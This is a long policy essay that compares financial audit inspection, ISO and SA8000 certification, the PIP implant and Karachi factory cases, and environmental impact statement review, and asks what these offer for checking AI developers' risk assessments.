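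The 2022 rates for the Big Four and for all firms are from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The 2025 rates and the counts behind the combined rates for BDO and Grant Thornton are from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

In 2024, inspectors faulted one in five of the Big Four audits they reviewed and about three in five of those by small firms outside the global networks. But the Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, so the average fault rate across all firms makes the market look less well audited than it is.

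IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers 52 jurisdictions. The share of audits with a finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and has risen every year since. In the latest survey, 292 of 836 audits (35%) had a finding, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*. The audit networks have agreed with IFIAR to aim for 24% by 2027.

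None of these figures is the share of *all* audits that are deficient. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, and 40% of the 100 difficult ones and 10% of the 900 ordinary ones are deficient. Its overall deficiency rate is 13%. If inspectors read 40 of the difficult audits and 10 of the ordinary ones, they should expect to find 17 deficient audits out of 50, or 34%. Reading only part of each audit lowers the rate they find, because there may be faults in the parts they didn't read. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the inspected audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

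Comparing randomly picked audits with those picked for risk gives some idea of how much selection matters. In 2024, PCAOB staff expected about 19% of the random picks to appear in Part I.A, compared with 37% of the risk-based picks. Firm size may explain part of this gap, since the random picks seem to come mainly from the larger firms. In 2023 the two rates were almost the same, at 39% and 40%, so assuming a fixed amount of bias would not reliably correct the published figures.

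The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, and the cause is disputed. Ho and Flook report that EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Since early 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Both the board and the SEC can remove findings before publication.

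Kramer admits this is speculation, because the process is confidential. But the PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement and has said nothing about this much larger one. If the big networks had found a far better way to audit, one might also expect IFIAR's figures to reflect it. That comparison is rough, since inspection methods differ between countries and reports take time to appear. A deficiency rate depends on both how well the auditors worked and how strict the inspectors were, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

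### Did inspection make audits better?

Researchers struggle to measure how inspections affect audit quality inside the United States, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits listed companies, leaving no uninspected group for comparison. Some foreign governments created such a group by refusing to let PCAOB inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection issued more "going concern" opinions (warnings that a client might not survive) and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, so it is less likely that the countries that refused inspections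 simply had worse auditors all along.

Inspections also seem to improve audits that inspectors would not examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients in 55 countries without US listings whose auditors were PCAOB-registered firms. These clients' audits also improved after a firm's first inspection, which suggests that firms changed their general habits.

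In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) asked whether audit firms respond to what inspectors write. American auditors give an opinion on a company's internal controls as well as on its accounts, and the opinion must be adverse if they find a material weakness. By 2009 regulators suspected that auditors were missing such weaknesses, and the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on them. DeFond and Lennox compared each audit firm's deficiency rate for internal control audits with the opinions it issued afterwards, for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. They controlled for fixed differences between firms and between years.

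Harsher inspection reports led to more adverse opinions. The predicted probability of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for an audit firm with a low deficiency rate (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for one with a high rate (the 90th). The version published in 2017 reaches the same main result. The extra adverse opinions went to companies that were misstating their accounts at the time, so they were deserved and not just a result of auditors failing more clients to protect themselves. Fees also rose at the firms inspected yearly, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

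Inspections are probably effective partly because they are a surprise. In a survey that Aobdia cites, partners at large firms said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose to inspect. Audit firms' own internal inspections are often predictable, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that teams put extra effort into the audits that will be checked, then return to their earlier level after a good rating.

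All of this research relies on outward signs of a good audit. In *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019), Daniel Aobdia compared fifteen such measures used by academics with the findings of people who had read the audit files, both in PCAOB inspections and in the firms' internal inspections. Three measures agreed with both kinds of inspection: restatements, audit fees and whether a client's earnings just reached zero or better. Seven agreed with only one kind, and five agreed with neither.

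Aobdia's earlier working paper, which covers 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, also weakens one part of Lamoreaux's case. Auditors who issued going concern opinions were more likely to have a serious deficiency, perhaps because they did less work when they felt the warning protected them from lawsuits. More warnings are therefore doubtful evidence of better auditing, and the other two signs are stronger support for Lamoreaux's conclusion.

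### The complaint about paperwork

Many auditors believe that inspectors reward good records over good judgment. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more generally that organisations under audit reshape themselves to be easy to audit, and that checkers drift from examining the work to examining the control systems around it. DeFond and Lennox cite interviews in which auditors attribute adverse findings to differences in professional judgment. Some auditors also say they did the work and only failed to write it down. *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, a July 2026 memo from the law firm King & Spalding, encourages audit firms to contest "rigid" comments while the political climate favours the firms.

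The complaint is partly right. When the file doesn't record a step, the PCAOB requires other persuasive evidence that it was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. An auditor who thought carefully but documented little of it can therefore be cited in Part I.A. But inspectors must consider any other evidence before they fault the audit.

The research suggests that inspection covers more than paperwork. Better record-keeping would not have led auditors to find more weaknesses at companies that were misstating their accounts. In Aobdia's working paper, a restatement raised the probability of a serious inspection finding by 11%, against an average probability of 27%. The survey of 107 partners at large firms also found agreement that inspectors concentrate on auditors' judgments and the sufficiency of their evidence, as well as on documentation.

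Still, the public measures in the working paper together explained only 6% to 15% of the likelihood of a finding. Some of the rest could reflect paperwork or individual inspectors' preferences. Aobdia suggests the measures also explain little because most of them mix the quality of the audit with the quality of the company's own accounting.

The PCAOB may now be moving closer to what Power described. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* calls for inspections "more acutely focused on audit firms' systems of quality control". Such inspections could expose a fault that affects hundreds of audits. But if inspectors read fewer files as a result, they would be less likely to notice a bank confirmation that came from the wrong party.

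### What does not carry over to AI

An AI regulator could copy much of this process, including the early deadline for closing the file, the unpredictable choice of what to read and the written exchange over each suspected fault. But it would have no equally detailed standards to inspect against. American accounting rules specify what a company's accounts must show, and auditing standards specify how to test them, so an inspector can name the requirement that an auditor missed. No comparable rule sets how many attempts a model should get at a question, or how many hours of red-teaming without a successful attack justify calling a safeguard robust. Auditors dismiss findings as differences in judgment even with detailed standards in force, and AI developers could do so much more convincingly without them.

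Later events can also show whether audited accounts were right, a check that AI risk assessments mostly don't get. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue that audits should be judged by whether the audited accounts turn out to be right. On that basis, they rate American auditing far more highly than the PCAOB's 46% deficiency rate for 2023 would suggest, because serious restatements have been rare since 2007. One of the four holds an Ernst and Young professorship. They consider the objection that, when accounts happen to be correct, this measure can't distinguish an auditor who did everything properly from one who did no work. They answer that the lazy auditor will eventually approve accounts that are wrong, and that over many audits this will show up as restatements.

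That answer is too generous, because a restatement happens only if someone discovers the error, and Wirecard's auditor looked accurate for years. But it is partly right in accounting, because a company that reports money it doesn't have will eventually be unable to pay a bill.

Suppose one AI developer guesses that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, while another reaches the same conclusion after months of careful testing. If no attack follows, both look right. They would probably look right even if both were wrong, because few people attempt such attacks and most attempts might fail for other reasons. Later tests can show that a model was more capable than its developer reported, and incidents can expose a weak safeguard, but neither shows whether an estimate of a very rare catastrophe was sound.

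The missing outcomes would also make it hard to judge the inspectors' work. Aobdia could check the PCAOB's findings against restatements, and DeFond and Lennox could check whether the extra adverse opinions went to companies with bad accounts. If an AI inspectorate reported fewer deficiencies every year, researchers would have little evidence to test whether the models had become safer.

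## How much does a management-system certificate prove?

Some AI developers can already show customers an independent auditor's certificate for their management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, records and regular reviews by which a company controls some part of its work. The best-known management-system standards are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to AI. A certifier checks whether the system has the parts the standard requires and whether staff use it, but gives no opinion on whether the product is safe. According to Trellis, a publication on sustainable business, procedures that conform to ISO 9001 do not guarantee good products, and a system that conforms to ISO 14001 does not guarantee that a company is committed to improving its environmental performance.

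### Who checks whom

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standards, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission in the case of AI, but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate sets up its management system, then chooses and pays a certifier. An accreditation body assesses the certifier, usually by reading some of its files and watching some of its audits. Oracle, for example, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers roughly as the PCAOB oversees audit firms, but they don't usually publish how often they find a certifier's work deficient.

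The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors examine the design of the management system. For ISO/IEC 42001, this includes the company's list of its AI systems and its assessments of their impact, according to Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, a certifier's own description of the process. In the second stage, auditors sample records and interview staff to see whether people follow the management system. Shorter visits normally follow each year, with a full renewal after three years.

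The standard leaves much of the content to the company. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The hypothetical developer that tested its model with 200 laboratory questions could therefore do well in an audit. A certifier would find a procedure for assessing risks, a record of the test and minutes of the meeting that discussed it. A strict certifier might object that the minutes record the result only as "noted", because managers are supposed to act on the management system's findings. But no clause forbids counting refusals as wrong answers, so the misleading score of 41% would probably pass the audit.

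### What companies do with the standards

Interviews inside certified companies show how much practice can differ from the documents. The Canadian management scholar Olivier Boiral described much of the adoption of ISO standards as ceremonial, with companies keeping up the paperwork mainly for the auditor's visit. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* drew on 65 in-depth interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms. It found that the firms tended to adopt the standard symbolically, and attributed this to circumstances inside each firm rather than to the outside pressure that scholars usually blame. Eight firms are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding suggests that symbolic adoption would persist even if customers stopped demanding certificates.

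Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities by how well they had implemented ISO 14001, and found that such differences affected environmental performance. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems did not perform significantly differently from firms without the standard, though this doesn't prove the two groups were identical. A customer who saw only the certificates could not have told which firms had implemented the standard well.

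The evidence for ISO 9001 is more favourable. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

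Matching makes it less likely that the adopters started out larger or richer, but it cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as better managers. Some customers also buy only from certified suppliers, so the certificate can raise sales even if nothing else changes. The injury figures are better evidence about safety than the sales figures, but they are the weakest of the favourable results.

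### The factory in Karachi

Ali Enterprises made jeans for export in Karachi, Pakistan. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, or nearly 300 by some reports. Many died behind locked exits, and survivors described barred windows. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson does not explain why the workers couldn't get out.

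Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers child labour, wages, and health and safety. Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, owns the standard, and a related body accredits certifiers such as RINA. Two inspectors had visited the factory that month before the certificate was issued, according to *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012).

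*Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012), by the labour-rights network Clean Clothes Campaign, adds that the factory was not legally registered, which a check with the authorities could have revealed. It also reports that RINA had subcontracted the audit. It quotes Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, as saying that managers installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

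RINA's auditors were not the only ones to miss the danger. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, said it had placed its orders in good faith and relied on an independent third party that audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* reproduces KiK's reply. The SA8000 certificate gave buyers a reason to stop checking the factory. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited it as proof that they had run the factory properly, according to a New York Times report in the archive News Sniffer.

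The locked emergency exits clearly violated SA8000, so an auditor who tried the doors on an ordinary working day should have refused the certificate.

### Which auditors report more

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied why some factory auditors report more violations than others. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, using records from 2004 to 2009 supplied by one of the world's largest social auditing companies. Most of these audits checked compliance with a brand's code of conduct rather than a certification standard. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not by how bad it expected a factory to be.

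The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The differences below are from comparisons that hold the other recorded factors constant.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The most highly trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more |
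| All-female rather than all-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed rather than all-male team | 7% more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but not statistically significant |

Experience on the job also helped, though each extra year added less, while a graduate degree made no significant difference. The payment result is consistent with an experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. It is also fairly convincing because the buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so a factory with something to hide could seldom arrange to pay for its own audit.

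The result for unannounced visits is surprising, given what Ahmed said about the extinguishers. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a modest one, so it doesn't show that unannounced visits are useless. The audits may also have missed things that a factory could not stage. For example, ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’* found that only 935 of 235,000 breaches in three years of factory audit reports were specific to gender. Abuse of women workers is hard to find in payroll records, and workers may not describe it to a stranger while their manager waits outside.

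Counting violations also ignores how serious they are. Short and colleagues counted each type of breach once, so a locked exit and inadequate first-aid supplies each added one to the total. A team that reports 8% more violations is probably more thorough, but its extra findings may not include the one that could kill people. The count fell with each repeat audit, and by the fourth it was 2.8 lower than in the first. The factories may have fixed their problems, or some may have learned what auditors look for. A buyer who knows only that a factory passed its fourth audit can't tell which happened.

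### The breast implants

A thorough auditor can still miss a danger if the job doesn't include looking for it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial-grade silicone that did not meet European standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

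European law required an outside body to assess how PIP made its devices. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system. When women and distributors sued TÜV, it argued that it had done the job the rules gave it, and a French appeal court agreed in 2015. According to TÜV's account of the judgment, reported by Clinica (2015), that job was only to check PIP's quality management, not to verify which materials PIP used or to test the implants.

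In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers need not inspect the products and may rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). But it did not grant them immunity. *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that liability still depends on national courts, which apply different rules.

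French courts disagreed about whether TÜV had failed in its duty of care. The appeal court in Versailles found in January 2021 that it had not, but judges in Aix-en-Provence found a month later that it had. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes their reason, an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. In another case, a court dated the discrepancy to 2002, eight years before regulators discovered the fraud, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* maintains that the company acted diligently and that the rules did not make it responsible for tracking down fraud. The conflicting judgments reached France's supreme court in 2023.

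Whichever court was right about the law, a quality reviewer could have found the discrepancy without opening an implant, by comparing gel purchases with production. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If the authorised supplier's invoices add up to 10 tonnes, the rest came from somewhere else or the production figures are wrong. PIP had much less control over the supplier's invoices than over its own quality manual.

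A reviewer could check an AI risk assessment in the same way. If a developer reports that it asked its model 500 questions ten times each, its logs should contain 5,000 answers. If it reports 400 hours of red-teaming by contractors, their invoices should cover about 400 hours. A large gap between the report and these records would show that the report is unreliable, though a match would not prove that the questions were good.

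### The certificates that AI developers hold

CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark" but warns that the certificate cannot guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

The first thing to read on a certificate is its scope, which lists the products and activities it covers. Microsoft says one certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Another Microsoft announcement lists Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a cloud service that includes models from OpenAI. Google Cloud lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app.

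These are mostly products and services that customers can buy, but developers' new duties also cover unreleased models and, in some cases, internal use. A reader can't tell from the scope line for the Gemini app whether the certifier looked at the team that tests new Gemini models for their ability to help with biological weapons. A cloud company's certificate for selling access to a model also doesn't show that the model's developer assessed it well.

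Even if the certificate's scope covers risk assessment, the certifier may not have judged the quality of the science. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 entry since October 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published the risk report containing the survey that METR criticised. The certifier may still have done its job correctly, because the standard requires a process for assessing risk but has no rules for designing a survey.

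### Allegations against Delve

Certificates and similar reports are worthless if nobody does the testing. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies pass security audits, of causing this on a large scale. The allegations mainly concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, and certificates for ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security.

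In *Delve*, DeepDelver published a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports, and alleged that Delve's clients, some of them AI companies, displayed security measures they had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central claims as fabricated evidence and rubber-stamping by audit firms. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. WeMoral also reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed.

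Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The company says it has never signed an audit report and that independent auditors are responsible for reviewing the evidence. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain identical descriptions of common security measures, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results. An auditor who examined hundreds of different companies should have drawn different samples and found at least a few faults. A court or an accounting regulator could settle much of the dispute by asking the audit firms for their working papers. IANS warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may carry the legal risk themselves.

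### When a certificate is informative

A certificate is informative only if a weak company is less likely to get one than a sound company. Let *s* be the share of applicants that are sound, *a* the chance that a sound applicant passes and *b* the chance that a weak one passes. The share of certified companies that are sound is then *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

Suppose half of all applicants are sound and 95% of those pass. If 90% of the weak ones pass too, 51% of certified companies are sound, so a customer learns almost nothing from the certificate. If only 30% of the weak ones pass, the figure rises to 76%.

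For a certificate to prove much, the standard has to contain a requirement that weak companies would fail, and the scope has to include the work in question. TÜV's certificate for PIP did poorly on the first condition because PIP could meet the requirements on paper without using the right gel. The auditors also need evidence that the client cannot easily stage or edit, such as a supplier's invoices. They should have little to lose by refusing a certificate. The results of Short and colleagues favour auditors who are well trained, new to the client and paid by someone other than the client. It would help if certifiers published how many applicants they turn away, so that outsiders could roughly estimate how hard the audit is to pass.

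A lenient audit can still be informative if weak companies don't bother to apply. Setting up a management system takes time and money, and a badly run company may never finish. This self-selection might account for part of the low failure rate among Levine and Toffel's adopters. But the effect weakens once every customer demands a certificate, because weak companies then have to get one too. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, argues that this market has already turned the SOC 2 report into "a checkbox exercise".

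For AI, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is most useful as evidence about governance. The standard requires internal audits, which most of the safety frameworks SaferAI graded lacked. If the certificate's scope includes the teams that assess new models, and the certifier is careful, it is fair evidence that somebody inside the company checks whether those teams follow the procedure. A reviewer who wants to know whether the procedure could detect a dangerous model should ask for the certifier's detailed findings and the company's list of the controls it left out, and then read the tests.

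## How has the quality of environmental impact statements been judged?

Financial and management-system audits mostly examine what a company has already done, whereas an AI risk assessment has to predict harm. Environmental law has required such predictions since the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study how a major project would affect the environment, and to publish their findings in an environmental impact statement, before they approve the project. The European Community adopted a similar directive in 1985, and many other countries have comparable laws.

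A typical environmental impact statement describes the project and its surroundings, predicts the main effects, compares alternatives and proposes mitigation (measures to limit the damage). The duty to produce one is the closest older equivalent of a duty to assess AI risks, because both require someone to investigate future harm before acting, and both leave much of the investigation to people who want to go ahead. In the United States, the environmental duty is purely procedural. The main difference is that a public authority usually decides whether a mine or motorway goes ahead, while under the American state laws AI developers decide for themselves whether to release their systems.

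### Grading with a checklist

Britain began requiring environmental impact statements in 1988, and Raymond Colley devised a method for grading them the following year. *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999) describes the version that researchers in many countries have used. A reader first answers narrow questions, such as whether the statement gives the size of the development, then uses the answers to grade broader topics, then four large areas, and finally the whole statement.

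The grades run from A to F, where C means "just satisfactory" and D "just unsatisfactory". Lee and colleagues chose letters because readers would be tempted to average numbers. A topic is satisfactory if a decision-maker could make an informed decision without seeking further advice, and extra length does not raise the grade.

Two readers grade each statement separately. They then compare their grades, reread the passages they disagreed about and try to agree on a joint grade. A 50-page statement takes each reader about three hours. Readers look for skipped tasks, unsuitable methods, data without a source and conclusions without reasons, which a specialist can then follow up. They aren't supposed to redo the analysis, so they would notice a noise forecast with no method behind it but could easily miss a wrong forecast based on a plausible method.

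Lee and colleagues tested successive drafts of their criteria on pairs of readers and reworded those that the readers had interpreted differently. They report substantial agreement, especially on the broader grades. This is better evidence than exists for most of the AI scorecards, but some agreement occurs by chance. If two readers each passed 70% of statements at random, they would still agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). Agreement on 80% would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

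Researchers judged about two thirds of the British statements they sampled from 1988–89 unsatisfactory, and about two fifths of those from 1990–91. Barker and Wood's *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (1999) found that the share of satisfactory statements rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to better guidance, training and experience. In South Africa, 92% of 24 reports on projects in national parks were satisfactory. A review of 19 Nigerian oil and gas statements from 1998 to 2008 found no sign of improvement over time.

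Environmental impact statements tended to be strongest in describing the project and presenting results. They were weaker in predicting effects, judging which effects mattered and comparing alternatives, often because the assessment had started too late for an alternative to be realistic. Concealed bias also persisted after presentation improved. AI developers may likewise improve presentation before analysis, because they can add a missing description within days but can't fix a weak prediction by rewriting it.

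### The Dutch commission

In the Netherlands, an independent expert body, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (Commissie mer), reviews environmental impact reports. For each report, it forms a working group of specialists who have no part in the project. They visit the site, read the report and meet the responsible authority to clear up misunderstandings, but they don't negotiate the wording of their advice. They then publish their view on whether the report contains all the information essential to the decision, which the authority still makes. Commissie mer (2026) describes its task as checking whether the research is correct and relevant and covers realistic alternatives, regardless of the outcome.

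A Dutch case shows what experts can add to a checklist. The government wanted to change the law so that the nuclear power station at Borssele could stay open after 2033, for 10 years, 20 years or indefinitely. According to Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026), the long-term technical studies of whether this would be safe were not finished. The commission concluded that the government could not yet justify any new closing date, however well it had described the options.

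The other case, from Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), concerned The Hague's plan to stop heating homes with natural gas. The commission asked the city to study cooling too, because residents whose new system could only heat were likely to buy air conditioners, which would affect the neighbourhood and strain the electricity grid. The city therefore had to consider how people would behave after the project was finished, just as an AI assessor has to consider what users will do when a model refuses them.

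The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment finds most reports incomplete. The table combines its annual figures. Those for 2015 to 2017 come from its *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*, and those for 2023 come from its *Annual report 2023*.

| Year | Sufficient at first review | Sufficient after the authority added information |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 34% | – |
| 2016 | 37% | – |
| 2017 | 30% | 80% |
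| 2023 | 9% (6 of 64) | 38% (6 of 16) |
| 2024 | – | 32% (8 of 25) |
| 2025 | 9% (6 of 68) | 18% (3 of 17) |

Reports may have become worse, but the figures are not enough to establish this. The commission counted reports with "major shortcomings" for the earlier years and reports that lacked essential information for the later ones. The second test may be stricter. The reports have also changed. Many now concern a municipality's strategy for its whole territory, and the commission says that the first strategies were often too abstract to assess for concrete effects. All nine assessments of such strategies that it reviewed in 2023 needed more information.

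The gap between 9% in the Netherlands and 71% in Barker and Wood's sample is also hard to interpret because the Netherlands was not among their eight countries, the samples are decades apart, and the standards differ. A checklist reader can give a C to a report with omissions, while one essential omission is enough for the commission to find a report insufficient.

The commission cannot make anyone improve a report. In 2023, authorities supplemented only 16 of the 58 reports that lacked essential information. The commission's influence comes partly from the courts, which give its advice considerable weight. In a 2012 case, a court accepted seven-year-old studies and noted that the commission had not objected to them.

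That influence makes the commission worth lobbying. Its 2025 annual report lists a newspaper article that accused the commission of softening a report under pressure from Schiphol airport. Dutch law no longer requires an independent quality review for complex projects. The responsible ministry began evaluating the effects of this change in autumn 2025, according to Omgevingsweb (2026).

### The EPA's grades

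In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on other agencies' environmental impact statements. Until October 2018 it also graded the drafts, using its *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria*. A letter code rated how harmful the project would be, from LO ("lack of objections") through EC ("environmental concerns") and EO ("environmental objections") to EU ("environmentally unsatisfactory"). A number rated how well the draft assessed that harm, from 1 (adequate) through 2 (insufficient information) to 3 (inadequate).

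A draft rated EU-1 was therefore an adequate study of a project that the EPA believed must not proceed as proposed. Graders of AI assessments could usefully rate the assessment and the model separately too. With a single grade, a developer who wrote an excellent assessment of a dangerous model would get either a low grade despite being honest or a high grade that hid the danger.

*Changes to EPA's Environmental Review Rating Process* (Environmental Protection Network and Save EPA, 2018), a protest letter from former EPA staff, lists the official reasons for ending the grades: drafts had improved, agencies found the written comments more useful, and people thought the EPA graded inconsistently. Fred Wagner, a lawyer quoted by Venable (2018), said the grades "stopped being helpful a long time ago" because the vast majority were the same one, "environmental concerns".

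The former staff replied that a bad grade got senior officials' attention in a way that a comment letter did not, and that agencies cooperated early to avoid one. Both sides may be right. Readers can learn a great deal from a bad grade because it is rare, even if they learn little from the grade nearly everybody gets. Bad grades may have stayed rare because agencies worked to avoid them.

The claim that drafts had improved is harder to check. Tzoumis and Finegold (2000) found in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time* that top ratings had become harder to achieve. Tzoumis (2007) describes this result in *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies* as a decline from 1970 to 1997. But the EPA may have become stricter, and quality could have risen in the two decades before the grades ended.

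### What American courts check

Opponents of a project can sue an agency over its statement, and for decades judges asked whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA requires a process but no particular result, so an agency may decide that other values outweigh the environmental costs. A court could still cancel an approval if it found that the statement wasn't thorough enough.

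*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Kavanaugh, 2025) narrowed the courts' role further. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board responsible for railways had held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeal court nevertheless cancelled the board's approval of the railway, because the board had noted but not fully analysed the effects of extra oil drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

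The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none, although three justices agreed only with the result, not with Justice Kavanaugh's reasoning. Kavanaugh wrote that NEPA covers the project itself, not separate projects that might follow from it. He wrote that judges should show "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about how deeply to study a question, if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if a statement is deficient, a court need not overturn the project's approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after further study.

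Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta expects more projects to proceed even when a court finds an error.

A sensible argument for deference is that judges are not ecologists and have no obvious way to decide how much a statement should say about wetlands. Dutch judges are not ecologists either, but they can rely on an independent commission's opinion. American judges now defer mostly to the agency whose work is being challenged.

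The rule about deficient statements also favours an agency that has already decided on a project. The more committed officials are, the easier it is to show that further study would not have changed their decision. A quality reviewer would count that commitment against the assessment, as with the hypothetical AI developer that announced its launch date before testing began.

In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures.

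### Did lawsuits make statements longer or better?

Critics argue that opponents of development have used a duty to inform to fight projects. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, blame certain lower courts for making NEPA "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to discuss every effect an opponent could mention, important or not. The railway board wrote 3,600 pages and still lost in the appeals court over two topics. Other agencies could easily have concluded that they should write more.

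Long statements are also harder for readers to use. A local council or a busy minister may never find the one prediction that should worry them if it is on page 2,140. AI developers could likewise make an important test result hard to notice, intentionally or not, by publishing it among hundreds of pages of other results.

One counterargument is that the threat of a lawsuit also makes agencies investigate things they would prefer to ignore. R Street Institute (2021) reports that the median length of a statement fell from a peak of 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, but warns that shorter statements could do as much harm as good. It found that agencies that took longer to prepare their statements tended to win more often in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued.

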